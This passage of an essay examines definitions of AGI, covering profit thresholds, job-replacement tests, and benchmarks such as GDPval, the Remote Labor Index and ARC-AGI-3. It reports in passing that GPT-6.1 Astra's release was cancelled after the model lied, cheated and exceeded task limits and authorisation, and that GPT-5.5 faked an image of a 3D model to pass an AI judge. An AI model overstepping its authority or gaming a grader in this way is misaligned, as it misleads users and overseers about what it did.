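Run rates are even less reliable. In late September 2026, press reports put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. On 8 October, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the higher number came mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's method of counting, which includes sales through cloud partners. Business Today instead reports that investors had added 70% growth to an August estimate of $40 billion. On either account, the reported figure fell by $20 billion without any change in what OpenAI's models could do. Multiplying OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by four gives a third figure, $40 billion.

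OpenAI's models could be profitable even though the company loses money, because a company's loss includes spending on products it has yet to sell. Suppose a firm spends $5 billion on training a model, and the next year the model brings in $8 billion after running costs. The model has made $3 billion. But if the firm also spends $15 billion on a successor in that second year, it reports a loss of $7 billion. To work out what the first model could earn, an investor would have to separate these costs. The more the firm invested in better models, the worse its reported profits would be.

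### A capable model with no sales

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI cancelled the release because the model did not meet its safety standards, according to a New York Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

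UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports how Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, explained the cancellation to Live Science. She said the model fell short in keeping to the limits of its task, getting authorisation for its actions and communicating with the user. GPT-6.1 Astra earned nothing as a product, while GPT-6 Astra, which was probably less capable at independent work, was already on sale.

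One can defend profit as a measure even here. An employer would not keep an accountant who moved money without permission, however good their arithmetic. Most jobs require staying within one's authority, so a model that exceeds its authority is worse at paid work. The cancellation reflected a weakness of this kind.

But earnings of zero greatly exaggerate the weakness. A company either releases a model or doesn't, so a model just below its safety standard earns nothing, while one just above it may earn billions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A comparable jump in ability isn't needed to explain why sales rose from nothing to those of a flagship product within a few months.

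### Replies in defence of the profit condition

OpenAI's contract required a system able to earn about $100 billion, whether or not it had done so. This answers the objections about GPT-6.1 Astra and about OpenAI's losses, because a model may be able to earn money that its maker chooses not to collect or spends on research. It does not answer the objection about competition. In the example with two sellers, neither model can earn much at a price of $10, although each could have earned billions if it had been the only one of its kind.

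The condition could instead be based on what a system would earn if nobody else sold anything similar. Both models would then pass or fail together, as they should under a measure of capability. But many narrow systems would also look far more valuable. A program that only routed telephone calls might earn $100 billion if it had no substitute and every business had to buy it. The ability to earn is therefore a better measure of capability than actual earnings, but it still does not distinguish a general system from a narrow one in high demand.

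Another reply is that profit is hard to fake. A developer can raise a test score by training a model on similar questions, without any customer having to pay for the result. It is much harder to persuade millions of people to pay for work that doesn't help them, and auditors check the accounts. This gives profit a real advantage over tests that developers choose themselves. The advantage is greatest for audited profits added up over several years, and much smaller for run rates, which companies can count in different ways. But even audited profits show only that a company made the money, not how it did so. Aramco's profits are real too, and they are not evidence of AGI.

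These two replies also conflict. If a company has to show only that its system *could* earn $100 billion, its evidence will include forecasts, which are easy to produce and easy to get wrong. OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 was 80% above its earlier forecast, even though it was forecasting its own spending over a short period. Requiring booked profits would restore the protection against fakery but bring back the problem of capable systems that earn nothing.

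The strongest reply is that a contractual trigger does not have to measure intelligence. The points about Aramco, Nordhaus and rival sellers are not objections to using a sum of money to protect Microsoft's investment. But someone who defends the clause this way can no longer cite a $100 billion profit as proof that a system is AGI.

A trigger of this kind can still affect what people learn about capability. *Pathways to AGI* argues that a threshold changes both companies' incentives even when the technology stays the same, and that it may reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do. The companies' public statements about AGI are then partly negotiating moves, so outsiders have to give them less weight.

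## Matching a workforce, job by job and as a whole firm

Other definitions of AGI leave profit aside and compare AI with a workforce. This comparison may mean that AI can do a firm's tasks, fill the firm's jobs, or do the work of the whole organisation.

At an accounting firm with ten employees, an AI that prepares a correct tax return from a client's papers can do one of the firm's tasks. To fill an accountant's job, it would also have to notice that a receipt is missing, persuade the client to send it, and remember in March what the client said about a house sale in October. To do the work of the whole firm, AI would have to choose which clients to accept, set the fees, share out the work in the busiest month and deal with a client who threatens to sue.

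Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. An AI that did 90% of the tasks in every job might still be unable to hold any of the jobs alone. Ten AIs that could each hold a job might duplicate one another's work or leave a client without an answer. An AI could also do a firm's work without filling every job in it, since it might not need a receptionist or a payroll clerk.

### The Economic Turing Test

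Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a test of jobs in an interview on Lenny's Podcast. It has four steps:

1. An employer takes on a worker for a particular job, for a trial of one month or three, without knowing whether the worker is a person or a machine.
2. After the trial, the employer decides whether to hire the worker.
3. If the employer chooses to hire and the worker turns out to be a machine, AI has passed the test for that job.
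4. Evaluators repeat the trial for other jobs and weight each one by pay. AI reaches Mann's threshold when it passes for jobs that account for 50% of all pay.

Lenny's Newsletter, which published the interview, presents the test as a way to tell when AGI has arrived. According to Podcasts Distilled, a summary of the interview, Mann prefers the term "transformative AI". Another summary, tmfnk's *Lenny's Podcast*, bases the test on whether a company would hire the AI for a three-month contract in the first place. That version is easier to pass, since an AI could win a contract with a good application and then do the job badly.

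An AI system gets no credit on the test for doing only part of a job. A three-month trial also covers much that a written exam does not, such as following instructions from weeks ago, getting on with colleagues and admitting mistakes before they become expensive.

Employers don't keep every competent person they try out, so the test needs a pass mark for each job. If employers keep 60 of every 100 human workers after a trial, it would be unfair to fail machines for not being kept every time. But one success would prove little, because some employers keep poor workers. A fair rule might pass machines in an occupation if employers kept them at least as often as people over, say, 20 trials. With several hundred occupations, that would take thousands of employers.

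It is also hard to hide from the employer that a worker is a machine. A bookkeeper who answers every email in four seconds, day and night, is obviously a machine. Its designers could slow it down, but the employer would then be judging a worse worker than the one on offer. Machines are even harder to disguise in physical jobs, because a patient would know whether the nurse was a robot. If Karpathy's guess is right and work that people could do from home makes up only 10% to 20% of the economy, machines could not reach 50% in a strictly blind test until robots could pass for people. Mann's threshold makes more sense if, for physical work, evaluators tell the employer which workers are machines and ask only whether the employer would keep them.

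### OpenAI's five levels and Musk's Macrohard

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale for measuring its progress towards AGI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) quotes an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced, while PYMNTS repeats fuller descriptions that Bloomberg attributed to a spokesperson.

| Level | Wording in Axios | Description in PYMNTS |
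|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can hold a conversation with people |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Spends several days acting on a user's behalf |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Develops innovations |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

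OpenAI thought at the time that it was at the first level and close to the second. The two sets of descriptions have different standards for the middle levels. A thermostat takes actions and a search engine can aid in invention, but neither works for days on someone's behalf or develops innovations.

Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, compared the scale with the charter's definition and asked where on the scale AGI was. The fifth level, AI that can do the work of an organisation, is the obvious candidate, but it differs from the charter's standard. An AI could do all the work of a firm that prepares tax returns and be no use for most other jobs. An AI could also outperform people at most jobs, one at a time, but be unable to keep a thousand copies of itself working towards one goal.

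The fifth level also leaves open which organisation AI must match. Two people can run a travel agency, and replacing them might be easier than replacing one good surgeon. A large drug company does things that no individual could do in a lifetime, so an AI that matched it would far exceed any one person's ability. The descriptions do not limit cost or specify how many people may remain to supervise.

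In August 2025 Elon Musk announced on X that his AI company, xAI, would build a software company made up purely of AI, jokingly named Macrohard. He argued that companies like Microsoft make no physical hardware themselves, so it should in principle be possible to simulate them entirely with AI.

Simulating Microsoft with AI, as Musk proposes, avoids one obstacle because a software company needs no robots to assemble its products. But Microsoft also runs data centres, negotiates with governments, sells to customers who want to meet a person, and answers in court for what it does. An AI could convincingly imitate all the documents these activities generate without selling anything. To show that the simulation had worked, Musk would need a standard for the result, such as products that customers keep paying for or a limit on how many people help behind the scenes. His announcement stated what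 he hoped to build but set no such standard.

### GDPval and the cost of checking

The two closest measurements so far are of tasks and projects. OpenAI built the first, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). *GDPval* covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American output. In each sector, it includes the largest occupations by total pay among those in which at least 60% of tasks are digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

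Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some files, and a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a legal memo. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For the main results, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by people and by AI on 220 of the tasks. Each comparison took over an hour, and two experts agreed 71% of the time.

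In the first results, from 2025, experts judged 47.6% of the work by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be at least as good as the human work. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report by Brand and Burnham (2026) for the research group Epoch AI.

Later scores are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, which Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with 1890 points. An AI judge compares the models only with one another, not with human work, so the points show which model is ahead but not how often it matches a professional.

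A win rate of 74% does not mean that a professional can hand over 74% of the work, because somebody has to find out which results are good. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the effect for an expert who asks a model for a draft, checks it, and does the task from scratch if the draft isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the time the model takes, R is the time the expert spends reviewing the draft, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the expert would need without AI. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% and worked about 90 times as fast as the expert, so M was about 4.5 minutes. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as without AI.

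With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have finished sooner without AI. Asking GPT-5 for new drafts until one is good enough raises the gain to 1.39. The need to check the work would limit the gain even with a perfect model. An expert who never had to redo anything would still spend about 113 minutes on each task, and so would work 3.6 times as fast as without AI.

The formula understates AI's usefulness by treating every draft that lost to the human version as useless. Experts most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts "acceptable but subpar", and a busy manager might use many of those. It also overstates AI's usefulness by leaving out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of the losing drafts were catastrophic, which in this benchmark covers mistakes such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. If GPT-5 lost 61% of the time, a firm that sent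 out a thousand of its drafts unchecked would send out about 18 catastrophic ones.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, measured larger pieces of work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, mostly by buying past work from people on the website Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, building plans, product designs, music and data analysis. Each comes with the brief, the files and the finished product that a professional delivered. On average, a project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less.

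Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed about 94% of the time, partly because most of the early AI work was clearly bad.

The best of the first six agents, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a total of nearly $144,000, or 1.2%, so its successes were mostly cheap jobs. One AI delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others produced corrupt files, childlike drawings made of simple shapes, or pictures of a house that changed from one view to the next. AI did best at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

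Scores rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8% of the projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, put Fable 5 at 16.1%, a figure that, according to The Decoder, was based on 218 of the 240 projects. Fable 5 still ranked first in the July 2026 edition of the official ranking, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which had no results for GPT-6 Astra or other models from that autumn.

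Some of this rise came from a better set-up for the AI agents. The first agents had an hour for each project and lacked much of the software a designer would use, as Brand and Burnham point out. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised each draft. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had almost the same set-up, so comparing them gives a cleaner measure of progress between models. But Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 for each project and Opus 4.8 had $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

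The $150 limit is also high for work that often sells for $200. If Fable 5 spent $150 on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each acceptable result would cost about $950, well above the average freelancer's price. The true cost would be lower, because many runs cost less than the limit and a sensible client would give the AI only work it does well. But a client who gave it every project could easily pay more than they had paid freelancers.

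### Why the two scores differ so much

In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks measure the share of work that AI does at least as well as a professional, so different scoring rules can't explain much of this gap.

The kind of work explains more of the difference in results. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and the results are typically documents, slides and spreadsheets, which language models produce best. The Remote Labor Index had to use projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, so it consists mostly of design, video and sound. It leaves out back-end programming, which handles the parts of a website that users never see, although programming is one of AI's strengths. Its projects also require software such as 3D modelling programs, which AI agents operate clumsily. The Remote Labor Index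 therefore probably understates what AI could do across all remote work.

Another possible explanation, which Brand and Burnham also mention, is that the freelance projects take people longer. GPT-5 and its rivals did worse on the longer tasks in GDPval, which supports this explanation. But the Center for AI Safety later found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. A project's length seems to matter less than the skills it requires. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

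The instructions may also matter. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts GDPval's detailed requests with the looser briefs that real clients write, though the difference is one of degree, since Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief contained enough information to finish the project. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect by cutting GDPval's requests to 42% of their length, for instance by removing hints about where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests because it struggled to work out what it needed to know.

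Results from a third benchmark suggest that cluttered files make office work harder for AI too. APEX-Agents gives AI tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, with the relevant documents mixed in among files from unrelated projects. The tasks take people about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, according to Brand and Burnham. The clutter may not be the only reason for the low score, because the designers also used AI to help make the tasks harder.

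Professional work is still hard for newer models. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* contains 122 long professional tasks with verifiable results. The best model on its list, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. Researchers are also extending GDPval. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes 83 additional tasks in 36 more occupations. These tasks have a median of six files to read, compared with one in GDPval.

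None of these percentages is a share of jobs. GDPval leaves out work that requires talking to other people, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out teamwork and contact with clients. An accountant spends much of the day on these things. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that professionals using a model with a very high score would spend less time producing documents and more time delegating and checking, but they don't think the score would show that AI could replace those professionals. Similarly, a GDPval score of 74% doesn't show that a model has met Mann's 50% threshold, because no employer has tried the model in 74% of jobs.

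### What AI companies measure in their own work

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their own research AI does. These figures measure work that is closer to that of a real organisation, because the AI has to deal with existing code, unclear goals and colleagues. They are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The figure covers only research and development, not the selling, hiring, legal work or accounting that a company of Anthropic's size needs.

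Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. The Center for AI Safety's experience with AI judges is a reason for caution. The Center adjusted an AI judge until it agreed with people about older models, then used it on newer ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and gave Opus 4.8 more than twice the human score. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it was supposed to have modelled in 3D, which a judge could have noticed only by opening the 3D model.

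Rating research is a different job, and Anthropic's raters may do it better. But that judge became more generous as the models improved, so a similar error could exaggerate both the level and the growth from 1% to 26%. The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, which suggests that the direction of Anthropic's trend is more reliable than its size. Anthropic could resolve much of the doubt by having outside researchers rate a random sample of the same work.

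OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's account of the result, adds that "people still set our research priorities". Although the system is named after a job, the definition describes tasks and leaves out other parts of a human intern's work, such as finding out which tasks need doing and learning from a supervisor's feedback after choosing badly.

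Help Net Security reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. A count of interventions doesn't show how much the help mattered. If a researcher spent two minutes restarting a crashed program, the AI did nearly all the work, but two minutes spent pointing out that the experiment was measuring the wrong thing may have contributed more than the other six hours.

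### More code without as much more software

Programming is the best place to study the effect of AI on a firm's output, because programmers adopted it early and their tools record almost everything they do. In a 2026 study, He and colleagues reported that pull requests about doubled with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. Twice as many pull requests means twice as much work for reviewers, but the product improves only if the changes are worth making.

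In another 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. But releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

The gap between the first two figures is what one would expect if writing code is only part of producing software. Suppose a release takes ten days, with 3.6 spent writing code and 6.4 spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. A rise of 180% means that programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, so the writing takes about 1.3 days and the whole release takes 7.7. The team can then produce about 30% more releases in the same time. This split is invented to fit the result, but under any split the time spent on other work limits the gain. If AI reduced the writing time to zero and nothing else changed, a release would still take 6.4 days, and the team could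 produce only 56% more.

Other explanations are less discouraging. Each release may now contain more improvements, so counting releases would understate the gain. Programmers may also use AI to write tests and tidy old code, which makes later work easier without producing a release today. Downloads are limited by how much software people want, so they could stay flat even if the software got better. Flat downloads still matter for claims about firms, because a software company exists to supply programs people use, and extra programs that nobody downloads add little to what it achieves.

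Employment figures show a similar gap between what AI can do and what has happened so far. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment had risen no more among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers. This reveals little about what AI can do, but it is strong evidence that firms had not replaced much of their workforce by mid-2026.

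### Coordination, checking and accountability

Much of a firm's work is fitting separate tasks together. Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which depends on the one before, and an AI does each step correctly 90% of the time. If its errors are independent and nobody catches them, it gets the whole project right only 35% of the time. If it does each step correctly 99% of the time, it gets the whole project right 90% of the time. An AI can therefore look excellent on separate tasks and still be unreliable on a project, and a modest improvement at each step can make it much more reliable overall.

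Firms cope with human error by having people check one another's work. AI can do some of this, and adding a second agent to criticise drafts improved results on the Remote Labor Index. But copies of the same model tend to miss the same mistakes. When Anthropic added an AI chief executive to its experimental shop, it had many of the same weaknesses as the AI it managed. A human reviewer is more likely to catch mistakes that the AI misses, but human review takes time, which the GDPval formula counts.

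Accountability is separate from skill. Clients want somebody to sue if a bridge collapses, and the law in many places requires a licensed person to approve a building's structure or a company's accounts. An engineer who signs a bad design can lose their licence, so a client who sees the signature knows that someone had a strong reason to be careful. An AI has no licence to lose, but its maker or the firm that uses it could accept the liability, and would then probably pay a person to check the work.

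These three functions affect the definitions differently. If AI cannot coordinate a long project or find its own errors, it lacks an ability that organisations need and does not reach OpenAI's fifth level. If it could do all the work but the law still required a human signature, it would meet a capability condition but fail an outcome condition.

### The reply that firms will reorganise

People who expect AI to match whole firms have a good answer to much of this evidence. Today's companies divide work into jobs, hold meetings and keep several layers of managers because one person can only know and do so much. Adding AI to such a company speeds up a few steps, but work still waits at the others, as in the software example. A company designed for AI could have one system track the whole project, test every change automatically, and cut most of the handovers where work now gets stuck.

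Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or even decades to spread through the economy, because firms first had to change their procedures and habits. A study of firms that have only just begun to use AI therefore cannot show what they will achieve once they have reorganised, and the 30% rise in releases may be only an early result.

Buyers of work already appear to be changing what they ask for. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that clients are combining tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours than others. The second finding gives some reason to doubt that people will soon disappear from the process, because clients are buying more human work on those projects. But it may only reflect the kind of client who starts an AI project, and OpenAI has an interest in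 good news about jobs.

Reorganisation can remove delays that exist only because people are slow or forgetful, but it may not remove the need to decide what is worth making, or to check a result when no automatic test exists. Software has more automatic tests than most work, and releases still rose far less than coding. A law firm or an architect's office would have fewer such tests.

The reply also makes the claim harder to test, because any disappointing result could be blamed on a firm not having reorganised enough. Supporters of the claim could address this by saying in advance what result would count against it. For example, a company could give one product to a team designed around AI and a similar product to an ordinary team, with the same budget and two years each. It would then compare what customers bought and how many hours people worked on each product, including any time spent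 fixing the AI's work.

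## Whether doing most paid work amounts to general intelligence

A firm that replaces its accountants with AI has no reason to care whether the AI is intelligent in general, as long as the accounts are right. Anyone who uses the charter's threshold to define AGI does need a link between paid work and general intelligence. The usual argument has two steps:

1. Paid work draws on the full range of human ability, because somebody somewhere pays for almost everything people can do, from proving theorems to calming frightened patients.
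2. A system that outperforms people at most of this work must have the same range, so it is generally intelligent.

### Abilities that markets pay little for

People are mostly unpaid when they teach their children to talk, look after elderly relatives or learn their way around a new town. The Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar worry about the charter, pointing out that tasks involving artistic creativity or emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value. It also suggests that markets may pay for such abilities indirectly, since creativity can produce a film and emotional intelligence can help a chief executive.

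The same answer applies to care and everyday learning. A woman who bathes her father at home uses much the same abilities as a paid care worker. A restaurant pays a new waiter while he learns the menu and the regulars' names. Almost any human ability is useful in some job, so the first step is roughly true of paid work as a whole.

The charter, however, requires only "most" paid work. If jobs that depend on comforting, persuading or looking after people earned 30% of all pay, a system that did the other 70% superbly would meet the definition even if it could not comfort a grieving widow. The same is true of any ability that matters only in a minority of jobs.

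Measuring work by pay makes this problem worse, because wages depend partly on scarcity. Nearly every adult can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed as a test for machines. Because the skill is so common, it earns far less than knowledge of tax law, which few people have. A threshold based on pay therefore gives most weight to rare abilities and least to those that nearly everyone shares, even though the shared ones are a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

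Aguilera Briones objects that "economic value is not a cognitive property". A machine, such as a ticket machine, can displace workers because it is cheap and works on a large scale, even if it doesn't match human thought. A machine can also match human thought in areas where there is no labour market.

### A thousand specialist programs

A thousand programs could each be better than people at one occupation, such as accounting or translation, but unable to learn a second. Together they would outperform people at all the paid work of their day. They could also pass Nilsson's employment test without being generally intelligent.

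The word "systems" in the charter leaves it unclear whether the thousand programs qualify. "Lorries that can carry a house" could likewise mean that each lorry carries a whole house, or that a fleet carries it in pieces. The programs qualify if they may together outperform people at most work, but not if each must do so alone, because each does only one occupation in a thousand.

The singular "system" in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft seems to require a single machine. An engineer could meet that requirement by adding a program that forwards each request to the right specialist program. Customers would then be using one product, and people commonly call such an assembly a system. Theph​rase "highly autonomous" doesn't exclude it either, since each program might work for months without supervision. The definition would have to require the ability to learn new work to rule out the specialist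 programs.

The specialist programs' weakness would show only as jobs changed. If 2% of pay moved each year to occupations for which nobody had written a program, the specialists would cover 98% of pay after one year and about 82% after ten. They would still cover more than half after 34 years, so they would pass a test of doing most paid work for that long without learning anything, even if the test's set of jobs were kept up to date. If the set were fixed, they would pass indefinitely.

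A defender of the charter can reply that nobody could build such programs, because the work within each job keeps changing. An accountant has to deal with new tax laws, new software and clients with disorganized records. A program that coped with all of this would already be learning a good deal. Training one system that can learn should also be much cheaper than writing a thousand that can't. Experience so far supports this reply, because the models that do well across GDPval's 44 occupations are general-purpose models rather than separate programs for each occupation.

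The reply implies that success at paid work is good evidence of general intelligence, but not the same thing. If a single model did most jobs without special engineering for each, a broad ability to learn would be a likely explanation. An evaluator could check by giving the model a job that did not exist when its developers trained it. Success at that job would be much stronger evidence of this ability than doing a few more percentage points of existing work.

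### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues make learning part of their definition. Theirs is the framework that grades a system's performance separately from its generality, and it defines the performance levels as follows:

| Level | Standard of performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
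| Exceptional (originally "virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

From the "competent" level upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so evaluators would compare an AI's English prose with that of fluent, literate English speakers. A "competent AGI" has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. The thousand specialists would therefore count as narrow systems, however good each one was. Morris and colleagues class AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow.

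"Levels of AGI" praises the definition in OpenAI's charter for considering what a system can do, regardless of how it works, and for offering economic value as a possible yardstick. It objects that a system can produce economic value only if somebody uses it, so it prefers a capability condition to an outcome condition. This objection is much stronger against thresholds that require booked profits or lost jobs, since "outperform" in the charter can be read as a capability.

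Morris and colleagues match the charter's threshold to "exceptional AGI", or the 99th percentile. That is a strict reading, since the charter sets no percentile. They also suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. That was three years after the charter, so it is weak evidence of what the charter's writers meant.

Morris and colleagues' framework can't yet be used to determine whether a particular system is AGI, because they leave open which tasks to test and how many a system must pass. They expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, since people don't do everything well either. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticise the framework for treating every system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied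 those tasks are. An AI that could do half of all desk jobs would be easier to place on their scale.

Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which argues that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. According to Kahn, the framework covers ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. To count as AGI, a system would have to do at least as well in all ten as the median adult in a sample of people with at least a secondary education. DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties that existing benchmarks measure worst.

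By this standard, an AI could also be generally intelligent and still fail the charter's test. An AI exactly equal to the median adult in every faculty would be AGI under the DeepMind framework. But it might do worse than the professionals in every skilled job it tried, because the median adult has not trained as a surgeon, a plumber or a translator.

### The psychometric definition

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and finding which results tend to rise and fall together. The paper adapts tests of this kind for AI and scores ten areas out of 10 points each, so an AI needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

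| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In tests by Hendrycks and his co-authors, GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, which every new employee has to do. They warn that developers can hide such gaps with workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a model can take in an entire codebase at once instead of remembering it from the day before. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. A lack of memory would therefore hold a system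 back both in their tests and in a three-month job trial like Mann's.

The paper nevertheless separates AGI from economic success. It gives the iPhone as an example of a narrow technology that can generate billions of dollars in value. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Replacement AI could come before or after AGI. For example, a system that matched a well-educated adult but cost $10,000 an hour to run would be AGI but would replace almost no workers.

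Critics object to adding up the ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% for speed and zero for storing memories still gets nine points from the two together. He doubts that a system unable to retain anything new can be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean of the ten areas. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero in the tenth therefore gets 90%. If evaluators multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, the same system would get zero.

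Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that a single total can mislead and recommend publishing all ten scores. The choice of average affects estimates of progress, such as GPT-5 being 57% of the way to AGI, but not the threshold for AGI, because no system can reach 100 with a zero in any area.

Aguilera Briones points out that a century of testing people cannot show whether the tests measure the same thing in machines as in people. Davis had a similar worry about giving machines human exams.

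### Chollet's definition by learning efficiency

The machine learning researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how much it already knows. ARC Prize, the foundation behind his benchmarks, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

An employer would usually prefer a system that already knew accountancy to one that needed a trainee's three years of practice. On Chollet's view, the first system's knowledge doesn't count towards its intelligence. Skill and the ability to learn also differ in a bright school-leaver, who could train for hundreds of occupations but can't yet do any of them. The thousand specialists are the opposite case, since they have every skill but cannot learn another.

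Chollet's original benchmark, ARC-AGI, uses puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of one grid changing into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, are more like small video games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, the standard is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. The score therefore depends on how much trial and error a player needs as well as on whether they finish.

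The main objection is that skill at these puzzles may not carry over to other learning. ARC Prize itself says the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Someone learning to manage a restaurant or comfort a bereaved client has no fixed rules and no clear sign of success.

### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, but ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

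ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can carry over from one step to the next.

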